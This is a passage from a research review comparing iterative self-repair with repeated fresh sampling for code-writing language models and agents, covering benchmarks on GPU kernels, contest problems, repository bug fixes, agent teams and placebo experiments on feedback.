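But the kernels from sampling were faster on average. Part of this difference may arise because the averages appear to include only correct kernels, and repair solved additional tasks that were probably harder to speed up. The share of all tasks with a kernel more than twice as fast as PyTorch avoids this problem, and it was also lower with repair than with sampling, at 4% versus 8% for GPT-5.4, 4% versus 9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 25% versus 30% for GLM-5.

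In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the task was to multiply two matrices, add a constant to each column and replace negative numbers with zero. In one of its ten fresh attempts, GPT-5.4 combined all three steps into one kernel, which ran 5.8 times as fast as PyTorch. In the repair run, it found a correct solution that left the multiplication to PyTorch and combined only the last two steps, which gave no speedup. On another task, the repair run produced the better kernel, 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, while the best fresh attempt was slower than PyTorch. Repair is good at fixing and polishing an existing design, while sampling can find a different overall design.

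*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GEAK, an agent that improves kernels over several rounds, though it did not compare GEAK with sampling at the same budget. Over the rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of the correct ones fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Kernels that became correct in the first round of repair averaged only 1.16×, which lowered the overall average even if no existing kernel became slower. Among 352 edits, few were aimed at speed, while 102 made no substantial change and 101 fixed masks, which determine the array elements that a kernel may read or write.

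Restarting can recover some of the lost variety. Zeng and colleagues' system ends a repair chain that has stopped making progress, summarizes what the model has learned, and starts again from the task and the summary. With ten attempts per task, restarts raised the share of kernels faster than PyTorch from 93% to 98% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 86% to 96% for GLM-5. These figures compare the system with and without restarts, since a comparison with the plain repair loop would also reflect the system's other aids.

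### Agents on contest problems

Sampling's clearest win comes from Dong and Shigida's test of agents. They used Codeforces problems that appeared after the release of the three models they tested, which included OpenAI's o3. They set the temperature to 0.5 where the provider allowed it. They limited spending to $2 per problem and, in a separate comparison, limited the number of calls to 50. One strategy was to ask repeatedly for a complete solution. Another was to run SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which could write files, run tests, submit its program to the Codeforces judge and continue working after a rejection. A third was to split the money equally among three separate agents.

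At every level of spending, independent attempts solved more problems than either kind of agent, for all three models and all three difficulty divisions. They also solved more for the same number of calls, so the agents' long, expensive prompts cannot fully explain the gap. The results appear as a separate set of curves for each model, without the exact scores needed to check whether the models' ranking changed.

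This was not a direct test of iterative repair, because not every call an agent makes produces a complete program. Dong and Shigida did not try a plain repair loop, which produces a new program on every call and might have done better than SWE-agent.

They did ask another model, GPT-4.1, to classify what went wrong in the failed agent runs:

| Weakness | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Algorithm too slow for the problem | 19.3% |
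| Repeated small changes to the same wrong approach | 7.4% |
| Ineffective debugging | 7.0% |
| Missing mathematical insight | 6.7% |
| Misunderstood problem | 0.9% |

Most of these failures began with the choice of approach, a mistake that a failed test does little to expose. In one case, the agent tried one slow method after another without looking for a fundamentally faster one. A fresh attempt has a chance of starting with a better algorithm. But the five categories add up to only 41%, and GPT-4.1 did not classify the failed independent attempts. Those may have had the same weaknesses, though each new call offered another chance.

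### Whether stronger models gain more from repair

Arimbur concluded that repair becomes more competitive as models improve. His weakest model lost three points by switching from sampling to repair, while Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout gained two and four. But Qwen3, which had the best first-attempt score of the four, gained nothing. Other work on small models is consistent with his conclusion. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study not specific to code, tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that, with equal token budgets, repeated sampling beat two well-known methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model writing kernels did better with more samples than with more reasoning, although the best strategy changed with the difficulty of the task.

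*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of model strength. Google's Gemini models had to write kernels for Google's AI chips in Pallas, a programming language with few public examples. Each task had a budget of 144 attempts. Sampling used all of them on fresh programs, while repair split them into 18 separate chains of eight, so repair also included a good deal of sampling. The score was the average speedup over Google's standard compiler, with any missing or slower kernel counted as 1×.

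The smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, found a correct kernel for 13 of the 50 tasks with sampling and 32 with repair. Tschand and colleagues then compared it with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the tasks. Under repair, Flash scored 1.07× and Pro scored 2.43×. Under sampling, Pro scored 1.07× and found a correct kernel for one task, compared with four under repair. Flash scored below 1.07× under sampling, and the lowest possible score was 1×. Pro therefore ranked first under both strategies, but it led by 1.36 under repair and by at most 0.07 under sampling. A benchmark that used only sampling would have made the two models look almost equal. With only five tasks, however, one successful kernel can change the average a lot.

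Other results go against the trend. On APPS, repair helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5, but on HumanEval it helped Code Llama more than GPT-3.5. GPT-5.4 is a clearer case, because repair had opposite effects on its results in two kernel tests, a difference that model strength cannot explain. In *CUDABeaver*, repair lowered its score by 5.6 points, the largest loss of any model there, while in *LLM4LLM* repair raised its share of correct kernels by 25 points.

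The starting point may explain part of the difference. In *LLM4LLM*, a fresh attempt begins with working but slow PyTorch code, and only the repair loop gives the model a failed kernel. *CUDABeaver* is a debugging test, so even a fresh attempt begins with a broken program. Repair therefore adds less new information there, and the model's own failed fixes may distract it. The budgets also differed, at five and ten calls.

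How well repair works also depends on the kind of mistake. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message identifies an undefined name, but when the answer is wrong, the model has to find the cause itself. In *JAXBench*, more than 90% of attempts without extra documentation failed because the model misused Pallas or invented functions. Even a strong model makes such mistakes in an unfamiliar language, though it may be better at using the error messages to correct them. But the messages left out many of the rules that a kernel had to follow, so adding documentation to the repair prompts raised the share of correct attempts by Flash from 5.8% to 37.3%.

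This suggests that repair should help strong models most on tasks where they still make mistakes that the feedback can identify. Sampling may be better even for strong models on contest problems, where they often choose the wrong algorithm. The explanation fits most of these results, but it fits HumanEval less well, because Arimbur found much the same mix of errors in weak and strong models there. No study has tested the explanation by varying the type of mistake while keeping the models and budget fixed.

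The measure of success can hide or exaggerate the effect. When a model already solves nearly everything, as GPT-3.5 did on HumanEval, neither strategy can improve its score much. When repair brings every model to 100%, as in *LLM4LLM*, the models can differ only in speed. The result also depends on how the best sample is chosen. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on programs that call external tools, using a written checklist instead of test results. One revision based on the checklist raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, more than four additional fresh attempts ranked by the same checklist did. Later revisions added almost nothing. Sampling might have done better if tests had been used to choose among the attempts.

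The newest models with scores in the table above came out before September 2026, so later models may behave differently. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (November 2026) improves on the earlier designs in one respect, by starting both strategies from the same failures. It tested agents that act by writing short control programs. Given five retries on 252 failed tasks, agents with written guidance recovered 85.3%, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts, a difference of 17 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Guidance also used fewer tokens. But fixed advice for each type of task worked about as well as advice chosen for the particular failure. At least in this case, the benefit of a guided retry did not seem to depend on an accurate diagnosis.

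## Same-budget comparisons on tasks that need many steps

An agent fixing a bug in a large software repository usually needs dozens of calls before it has anything to submit. Sampling single calls does not work on these tasks, because a model cannot write the fix without seeing the relevant files. A fixed budget can instead go to one long run, in which the agent can keep working if a submitted solution fails, or to several shorter runs that each start from the original repository.

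Restarting wastes more of the budget on these tasks than on short programs, because each run has to find and read the same files again, and a run that is too short never reaches a solution. Suppose a task takes at least two million tokens, and a run of that length succeeds 40% of the time, while a run of ten million succeeds 60% of the time. With a budget of ten million tokens, one long run has a 60% chance of solving the task, five runs of two million have a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten runs of one million have no chance.

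Iterative repair and repeated sampling also overlap. Even a short run includes a cycle of editing, testing and revising, so studies of long tasks mostly compare different amounts of repair.

### What another submission adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and compares three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Two of the five benchmarks involve software, namely SWE-Bench Pro (100 repository tasks) and Terminal-Bench (86 command-line tasks). The other three are FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Every model used the same simple scaffold and ran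 each task five times per condition, with up to 30 million tokens per run on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on the other benchmarks.

After each submission, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In one condition, the agent also received feedback on whether its answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. A run ended when the tokens ran out or when another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. With feedback, it also ended at the first correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points the later submissions added to the score of the first.

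| Benchmark | No feedback | Told whether correct |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |

On the software tasks, most of the gain came without feedback. Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. These figures count a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the agent could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues judged each run by a single submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that reached a correct answer kept it.

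Long runs on SWE-Bench Pro also made little use of their budget. Agents achieved 90% of the gain within three or four submissions. With feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer, 31.0% ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Longer searches helped more on Terminal-Bench, where agents needed five submissions with feedback and 14 without it to achieve 90% of the gain.

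An agent that gets no verdict on its submission can still run its own tests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much this helps on 200 bug fixes from SWE-bench, an older collection of repository tasks. They varied how much three agents could run project code, from not at all to without limit, and kept everything else the same. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, unlimited execution raised the share of solved tasks by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens.

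Running tests helped the two commercial agents so little because their own tests rarely exposed a wrong fix. Between 81% and 100% of their failed fixes had passed the tests that the agent selected. For the third agent, OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only 11% of failed fixes passed its own tests. It usually had evidence that something was wrong, but it solved 10% of tasks with or without execution. Repair needs both a failing test and a model that can act on the failure, and each of these agents usually lacked one of them.

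These results may not carry over to harder tasks. Claude Code edited the right file in over 95% of cases even without running anything, so the bugs were fairly easy to locate. Lin and colleagues also did not compare the loop with independent runs, so their study shows how much one kind of feedback adds to a loop, but not whether restarting would have been better.

### When a longer run stops helping

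*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, which combines coding, web search, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and tests ten models on it. The paper also varies the length of the run for five of these models. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the scaffold prompted it to continue until its context reached a set length.

Accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes failed at a longer length on tasks they had solved at a shorter one, which may mean the accumulated history misled them. Chance also played a part, because each length was a new run. Summaries of earlier work and feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores of the two models tested with them, but their accuracy still leveled off.

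The paper defines the plateau as the length after which no further increase brings a statistically significant gain. For example, Qwen3-235B improved on web search up to a context of 112,000 tokens. The lower confidence bound on the change from 112,000 to 128,000 was −4.5 points, so there was no statistically significant gain. However, a small gain would be hard to detect with 189 tasks run once at each length.

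Different scoring rules probably explain part of the contrast with the Security Institute's study, where scores never fell as runs grew longer. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run for any correct submission it had made, so extra work could not lower its score. In General AgentBench, an agent that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one loses the point.

### One long run or several shorter ones

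McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole token budget with ten runs that had a tenth of it each. They reanalyzed the ten runs they already had for each task, five with feedback and five without. A run counted as a success only if it reached a correct answer within its share of the tokens. For HealthBench, which has graded scores, success meant scoring above the median.

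| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

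The ranking of the two strategies reversed as the budget grew. On SWE-Bench Pro, one long run solved more tasks than ten short ones until the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per short run. On questions that need no files or tools, the reversal came at a much smaller budget, because even a very short run can produce an answer.

The short runs could submit more than once, so the test compared ten short repair loops with one long loop. The single run also seldom used its full token allowance, since most failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro stopped when the agent began to repeat itself. Some of the ten runs' advantage may therefore come from using tokens that a single run would have left unused.

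*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) found a crossover in the opposite direction. It asked agents to build machine-learning models from tables of data, for instance to predict which customers would leave a bank. With restarts, each call built a complete model from scratch. In the structured loop, the agent chose at each call whether to plan, inspect the data, build a model or fix an error, and it received hints and validation scores. Both methods had up to eight calls. The evaluator then chose the model with the best validation score and tested it once on hidden data. A score of 0 matches a trivial model and 1 matches a good reference model. Runs without a valid result score 0.

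| Calls | Loop, hidden test | Restarts, hidden test | Loop, validation | Restarts, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.252 | 0.164 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.412 | 0.639 | 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.716 | 0.691 |
| 8 | 0.754 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.703 |

The rows for fewer than eight calls come from cutting the full runs short. In the hidden-test columns, a run gets credit only if it had already produced the model that the evaluator eventually chose, so these columns understate what both strategies could achieve at those budgets. The validation columns use the best model available at that point and are a fairer guide. On both measures, restarts were clearly ahead at two calls, the difference was small at four, and the loop was ahead at six, although its validation lead there was within the margin of error.

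The crossovers run in opposite directions because the strategy that needed more preparation lost at small budgets, and that was a different strategy in each case. In *GRACE-DS*, the loop used its first calls for planning and inspection, and after two calls only 35% of its runs had produced any model, compared with 97% for restarts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the independent runs needed more preparation because each had to repeat it.

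One task accounts for nearly all of the loop's final lead. When agents had to predict the results of a nuclear-fuel simulation, the loop scored 0.983 and restarts scored 0.356. Across the other nine tasks, the loop's average advantage was less than 0.01, and restarts scored higher on six. Inspecting the data may have mattered more than revising the model. When Tsymbalov and colleagues removed the inspection stage, the loop's score fell to 0.670, just below the 0.686 for restarts.

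The loop also used about 2.1 times as many tokens as restarts did. But even with a larger budget, restarts would probably not have caught up, because going from four restarts to eight raised their score by only 0.014.

### Teams as a mixture of the two

Agents can also share results within small, independent groups. In a study of parallel agent teams, Wang and colleagues gave each team of ten agents a forum where members could post what they had tried and how it scored. Members could build on one another's attempts, as in repair, but nothing was shared between teams, as in repeated sampling. The 12 tasks included writing fast kernels and completing formal proofs, and on most of them each agent worked for 12 hours.

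Wang and colleagues split 100 Qwen3.8-27B agents into ten teams, and the best team beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one, though they ran the large team only once or twice per task. Agents often copied a teammate's best solution, which spreads progress quickly but can leave a large team with only one approach.

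The best strategy depended on the budget here too. On a task that involved locating a source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten independent agents scored 79.9 on average, while a single team of ten scored 76.5. With 100 agents, the best team scored 109.0 and the best independent agent 89.3. A single team's score varied a lot from run to run, so choosing the best of several teams raised the score considerably.

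Letting one agent work longer helped little on the one task where Wang and colleagues examined it. Agents building a classifier averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two independent agents averaged 57.6 after six hours, and a team of two averaged 57.4. With two agents, the benefit seems to have come from a second attempt rather than from sharing. However, the six-hour scores came from agents that had planned for twelve hours, and agents with a shorter deadline might have worked differently.

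### Choosing between finished runs

All the comparisons between one run and many assume that a checker can pick out the correct solution. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs led one long run by only 2.8 points, so the lead would disappear if the checker rejected the correct solution on one in 25 of the tasks that the ten runs had solved.

In General AgentBench, going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by about half. Each model then chose one of its own runs by comparing them two at a time and keeping the one it judged better. These choices fell well short of a perfect selector's, succeeding less often in all four kinds of task, and success sometimes declined as the number of runs grew.

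A stronger judge did not solve the problem. GPT-5 usually judged other models' runs worse than those models judged their own, perhaps because their way of working was unfamiliar to it. That comparison relies partly on a different measure, how often a judge recognizes a correct run as correct. A judge that approved everything would get a perfect score, so this measure does not show how often a user would receive a working solution.

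### Which models changed places

In the Security Institute's study, *GRACE-DS* and the study of agent teams, the ranking of strategies changes as the budget grows. Only *GRACE-DS* lists the scores of several models under both restarts and a loop, and the ranking of the models also differed between the two. It also tested a free-form loop, closer to plain iterative repair, in which the agent kept its earlier work and saw errors and validation scores but had no set stages. Restarts and both loops were limited to eight calls, though the free-form loop used only about six on average.

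| Model | Restarts | Free-form loop | Structured loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.790 (1st) | 0.569 (4th) | 0.820 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.722 (2nd) | 0.357 (7th) | 0.782 (3rd) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.699 (3rd) | 0.704 (2nd) | 0.713 (7th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.688 (4th) | 0.573 (3rd) | 0.775 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.659 (5th) | 0.447 (6th) | 0.734 (6th) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.655 (6th) | 0.564 (5th) | 0.764 (5th) |
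| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.651 (7th) | 0.724 (1st) | 0.788 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.626 (8th) | 0.277 (8th) | 0.657 (8th) |

Between restarts and the structured loop, 9 of the 28 pairs of models switched order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.36. Chance could explain these reversals. Each score averages 60 runs, and the paper gives no error margins for individual models, but its margin for all models together implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for one model's gain. If all eight models truly gained the same amount from the loop, errors of that size would produce a spread of about 0.12 between the largest and smallest measured gains, which matches the actual spread of 0.12. The nuclear-fuel task is another reason for doubt, because a model that failed it with restarts and solved it in the loop would gain about 0.1 from that task alone.

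The models responded differently to the change between restarts and the free-form loop, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. Thirteen of the 28 pairs of models reversed order, and tau was only 0.07. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.07 while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 0.37, a spread of 0.44. Chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 0.17.

But the difference may have little to do with skill at repair. Only 69% of runs in the free-form loop ended with a valid result, compared with 96% for restarts, often because the agent had broken one of the environment's rules. The free-form runs that received a score averaged 0.762, compared with 0.716 for restarts. The ranking in the free-form loop therefore probably depends a good deal on which models could follow the rules over several calls. The two loops also ranked 10 pairs of models in opposite orders, so the design of the loop affected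 the ranking about as much as the choice between looping and restarting.

General AgentBench shows that model rankings can change even when the strategy stays the same. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3-235B led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40.1% to 27.5% when the agents had only the tools meant for that benchmark. When they also had the tools for every other kind of task, Qwen3-235B fell to 23.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 27.5%. Across the ten models, 8 of 45 pairs changed order.

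On all five benchmarks in the Security Institute's study, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting the budget into ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 even did worse on Terminal-Bench with ten runs than with one. On SWE-Bench Pro, telling agents whether their answers were correct also helped newer models less. Since the newer models usually already scored higher, splitting the budget should narrow their lead. But the study plots each model's gain without listing its scores under both plans, so it doesn't show whether any model overtook another.

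Wang and colleagues found that a good strategy can make up for a weaker model. On a task of completing formal proofs, one agent using OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-sol beat one team of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents. But eight Qwen teams, which together cost as much as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, scored 52.0 against the five agents' 47.9. The researchers compared the models at this price on eight tasks, and Qwen teams won on four. GPT-5.6-sol never worked in teams, so the order might have been different if both models had used the same strategy. Teams also helped some models more than others. On the same proof task, ten Qwen teams scored 54.8 against 19.0 for 100 independent Qwen agents, while independent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents stayed about a point ahead of DeepSeek teams.

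## Experiments on why models respond differently

The failed program and the feedback in a repair prompt can each change a model's chance of success. To separate their effects, some researchers use a placebo. They show the model its failed program with a message that contains no useful information, then compare the results with those from real feedback and from a fresh attempt.

### A placebo test of repair

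Verma ran a test of this kind in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were the 378 short Python problems in a benchmark called MBPP+. Each model first wrote one program per task with randomness turned off. When that program failed, the model had up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8 and stopped at the first success. Verma repeated the retries under four conditions, which differed only in what followed the task in the prompt:

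- **Fresh attempt:** nothing.
- **Placebo:** the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- **Test feedback:** the failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Reflection:** the same test feedback, with an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The table shows the share of tasks solved before any retries and after up to eight.

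| Model size | No retries | Fresh attempts | Placebo | Test feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Showing the two smaller models only their failed program lowered their scores by 6 to 7 points compared with fresh attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Real test output raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points over this placebo, and none of these gains was significant either. Feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12 points over no retries, but fresh attempts raised it by 18.

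Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to reproduce or lightly edit a failed attempt it has been shown. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. A near copy of a wrong program usually wastes a call. Reflection reduced the near copies by about a third, and at every size it scored at least as high as any other condition that showed the failed program. But at the smallest size, it used 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts.

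A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks and found no significant change in the scores. This makes distraction a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because Verma tested only first attempts, whereas the loss from failed programs built up over eight retries.

The loss also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder. The placebo lowered scores by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and by 4.5 points at 6.7 billion. Across six configurations, including one Qwen model at two levels of numerical precision, models with better first attempts lost less, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that copying does less harm when the failed program is closer to being right.

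Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a weaker model fails more tasks at first and so can lose more on the retries. In five configurations, the loss was between 11% and 18% of the tasks that the model initially failed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 7%. Only the Qwen figure clearly suggests that anchoring does less harm as models improve.

These experiments cannot show how much large models gain from feedback. A small model may get nothing from a test result because it cannot interpret it, while a stronger model might use the same result to find the bug. Even among small models, the evidence on feedback is mixed. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Each method got four more attempts per case. Writing fresh programs solved 26 cases, 18 more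 than retries that showed the model only its failed program. Retries that also showed real test results solved 26 cases too. That was 15 more than retries with generic advice in the same format, although generic advice did better in a small separate sample.

In İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), repair guidance learned from past errors worked no better than its placebo. The small-model studies therefore conflict on whether the content of feedback helps, but in all of them, showing the model only a failed program made results worse. None showed a clear advantage for repair over fresh attempts.

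The size of the harm also depends on the task and the instructions. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, the study of programs that control robots, tested the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for which Verma found only a small loss. The model did better with guided retries than with fresh attempts when the prompt left out the failed program. When the prompt included that program and asked for an edit, the model recovered 21.4% of its failures, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. The request to edit may have caused some of this drop by discouraging the model from starting over.

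### Repairing only the suspect lines

If rewriting a whole failed program leads to near copies, it might help to keep most of the program and replace only the lines that seem to be wrong. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this in September on models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, which are larger than those in the placebo studies. The method gives each line a suspicion score based on which tests run it:

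score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here F is the number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. If a program fails two tests, a line that only those two tests run scores 1, and a line that six passing tests also run scores 0.5. The model then rewrites the most suspicious lines, seeing the code before and after them but not the test results. Jha compared 16 of these edits with 16 fresh programs and with 16 edits to a randomly chosen, equally long part of the program.

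The method could rarely be used, because the tests available to an ordinary user pointed to specific lines in only 44 of 488 failed programs (9%). The most common obstacle was that the program passed all of those tests and failed only hidden ones. With hidden tests, Jha could locate suspect lines in 177 programs. Even then, 10.1% of fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% of the edits. Fresh attempts solved 40 tasks that the edits did not, and the edits solved 3 that fresh attempts did not.

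In 48.9% of the edits, the model wrote back exactly the lines that had been removed. Even among attempts that did change the program, fresh ones succeeded more often than edits (11.3% against 8.5%). Widening the typical edit from one line to five nearly eliminated exact copying, but edits still succeeded less often than fresh attempts. Mistral-Small-24B, which Jha tested separately, copied the removed lines in only 26% of its edits but had the largest gap of any model, with 0.6% of edits succeeding against 11.9% of fresh attempts. Keeping the rest of a program fixed may keep a model stuck with a bad design even when it writes something new.

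Each edit used about 22 output tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh program. With roughly the same number of output tokens, 16 edits solved 6.8% of the tasks and one fresh attempt solved 10.1%.

Models responded differently here too. Gemma-4-26B did slightly better with edits, though within the margin of error, while Qwen3.6-27B did clearly worse with them, by 9.1 percentage points per attempt. But in *CUDABeaver*, where Qwen3.6-27B receives error messages and can rewrite the whole program several times, it does better with repair than with sampling.

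### Repetition in the CUDABeaver results

Data from *CUDABeaver* can be used to check whether copying explains why larger models score better with either repair or sampling. Li and colleagues recorded how often a repair run ended because the model resubmitted its previous program unchanged or produced the same error three times in a row. The table shows both rates for the tasks each model never solved, next to the difference between its repair and sampling scores.

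| Model | Resubmitted its last program | Stuck on the same error | Repair score minus sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 71.9% | −5.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.1% | 84.6% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11.2% | 84.3% | +9.9 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 38.5% | 57.1% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7% | 44.7% | +5.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.8% | 44.6% | +0.5 |

Copying does not determine which strategy suits a model, since the models that copied most did not gain least from repair. Qwen3.6-27B repeated itself on about half of its failed tasks and still did better with repair, while GPT-5.4 never resubmitted its last program and did better with fresh attempts. Across the six models, the correlation between copying and the gain from repair is slightly positive, at about 0.2, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

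This rules out the rate of exact copying as a simple predictor of whether a model does better with repair or repeated sampling, but it does not rule out anchoring. The copying rates cover only failed tasks, while a model's gain from repair comes from tasks it solved. An exact match is also a stricter test than Verma's measure of similarity, so it would miss small changes to the same wrong approach. GPT-5.4 may have made such changes, which would fit its tendency to get stuck on one error.

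Whether a model does better with repair or repeated sampling also depends on how much it gains from fresh attempts. With repair, GPT-5.4 went from solving 14.5% of tasks on the first call to 29.1% by the end, the largest improvement of any model in the table. But it solved even more, 34.7%, with five fresh attempts. Qwen3.6-27B went from 10.3% to 19.2% with repair but solved only 13.6% with five fresh attempts. Perhaps its fresh attempts were much alike, but Li and colleagues did not report how similar they were.

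Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for repair and 1.0 for sampling, which complicates these comparisons. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 15.5% of tasks on its first repair call but only 13.1% with five fresh attempts. Five attempts should solve more tasks than one unless each attempt is less reliable, so the higher temperature may have lowered this model's accuracy. That could account for part of its advantage with repair over sampling, which is the largest in the table.

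The stopping rules may have affected GPT-5.4 in the opposite direction. Stopping after three identical errors can leave two of the five calls unused. *CUDABeaver* also counts a program as a success only if it is fast enough as well as correct, but the loop had no feedback category for one that was correct but too slow, so a run may have ended with a slow fix. GPT-5.4's repair runs found a correct program for 55.5% of tasks, but only 30.0% met the required speed. Fresh attempts might have had the same problem, and we can't tell how much of the difference it explains without a correctness-only score for sampling.

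### Changing the feedback and the history

Changing the repair loop can also change which strategy works better for the same model. Li and colleagues tested repair with five kinds of feedback, from none to the raw error output. Their standard setting sorted errors into categories and used a prepared message for each. The table compares sampling to repair without feedback and to repair with the feedback that worked best for each model.

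| Model | Sampling | Repair, no feedback | Repair, best feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7% | 31.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.1% | 18.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.1% | 16.9% | 25.8% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.6% | 9.9% | 19.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 16.9% |

Without feedback, repair scored below sampling for five of the six models. This is similar to what Verma saw with the placebo, though the difference in temperature and the stopping rules may also have contributed. The best feedback raised repair's scores by 4 to 13 points, so larger models seem to benefit much more from error messages than Verma's small models did.

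GPT-5.4 scored 43.7% with the raw error output, well above its sampling score. With the standard messages it scored 29.1%, slightly lower than with no feedback. Whether it did better with sampling or repair thus depended on how the loop presented the errors. Qwen3.6-27B, however, scored lower with the raw output (15.0%) than with the standard messages (19.2%).

With the best feedback for each model, repair matched or beat sampling in all six cases. This comparison favors repair because it uses the best of five repair scores but only one sampling score. If the five feedback settings were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of two points, the best of the five would still score about 2.3 points above average. That could explain most of Kimi-k2.6's 2.8-point lead, but not GPT-5.4's 9-point lead. The results do vary noticeably between runs. GLM-4.7 scores 12.7% and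 16.9% in different tables for what appears to be the same setting.

The amount of history matters too. Li and colleagues also tried showing fewer than the standard four attempts, and four of the six models did better when they saw only the latest one:

| Model | Latest attempt only | Last four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.7% | 21.6% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 24.4% | 18.8% |
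| GLM-4.7 | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 19.7% | 23.9% with two or three, 23.0% with four |

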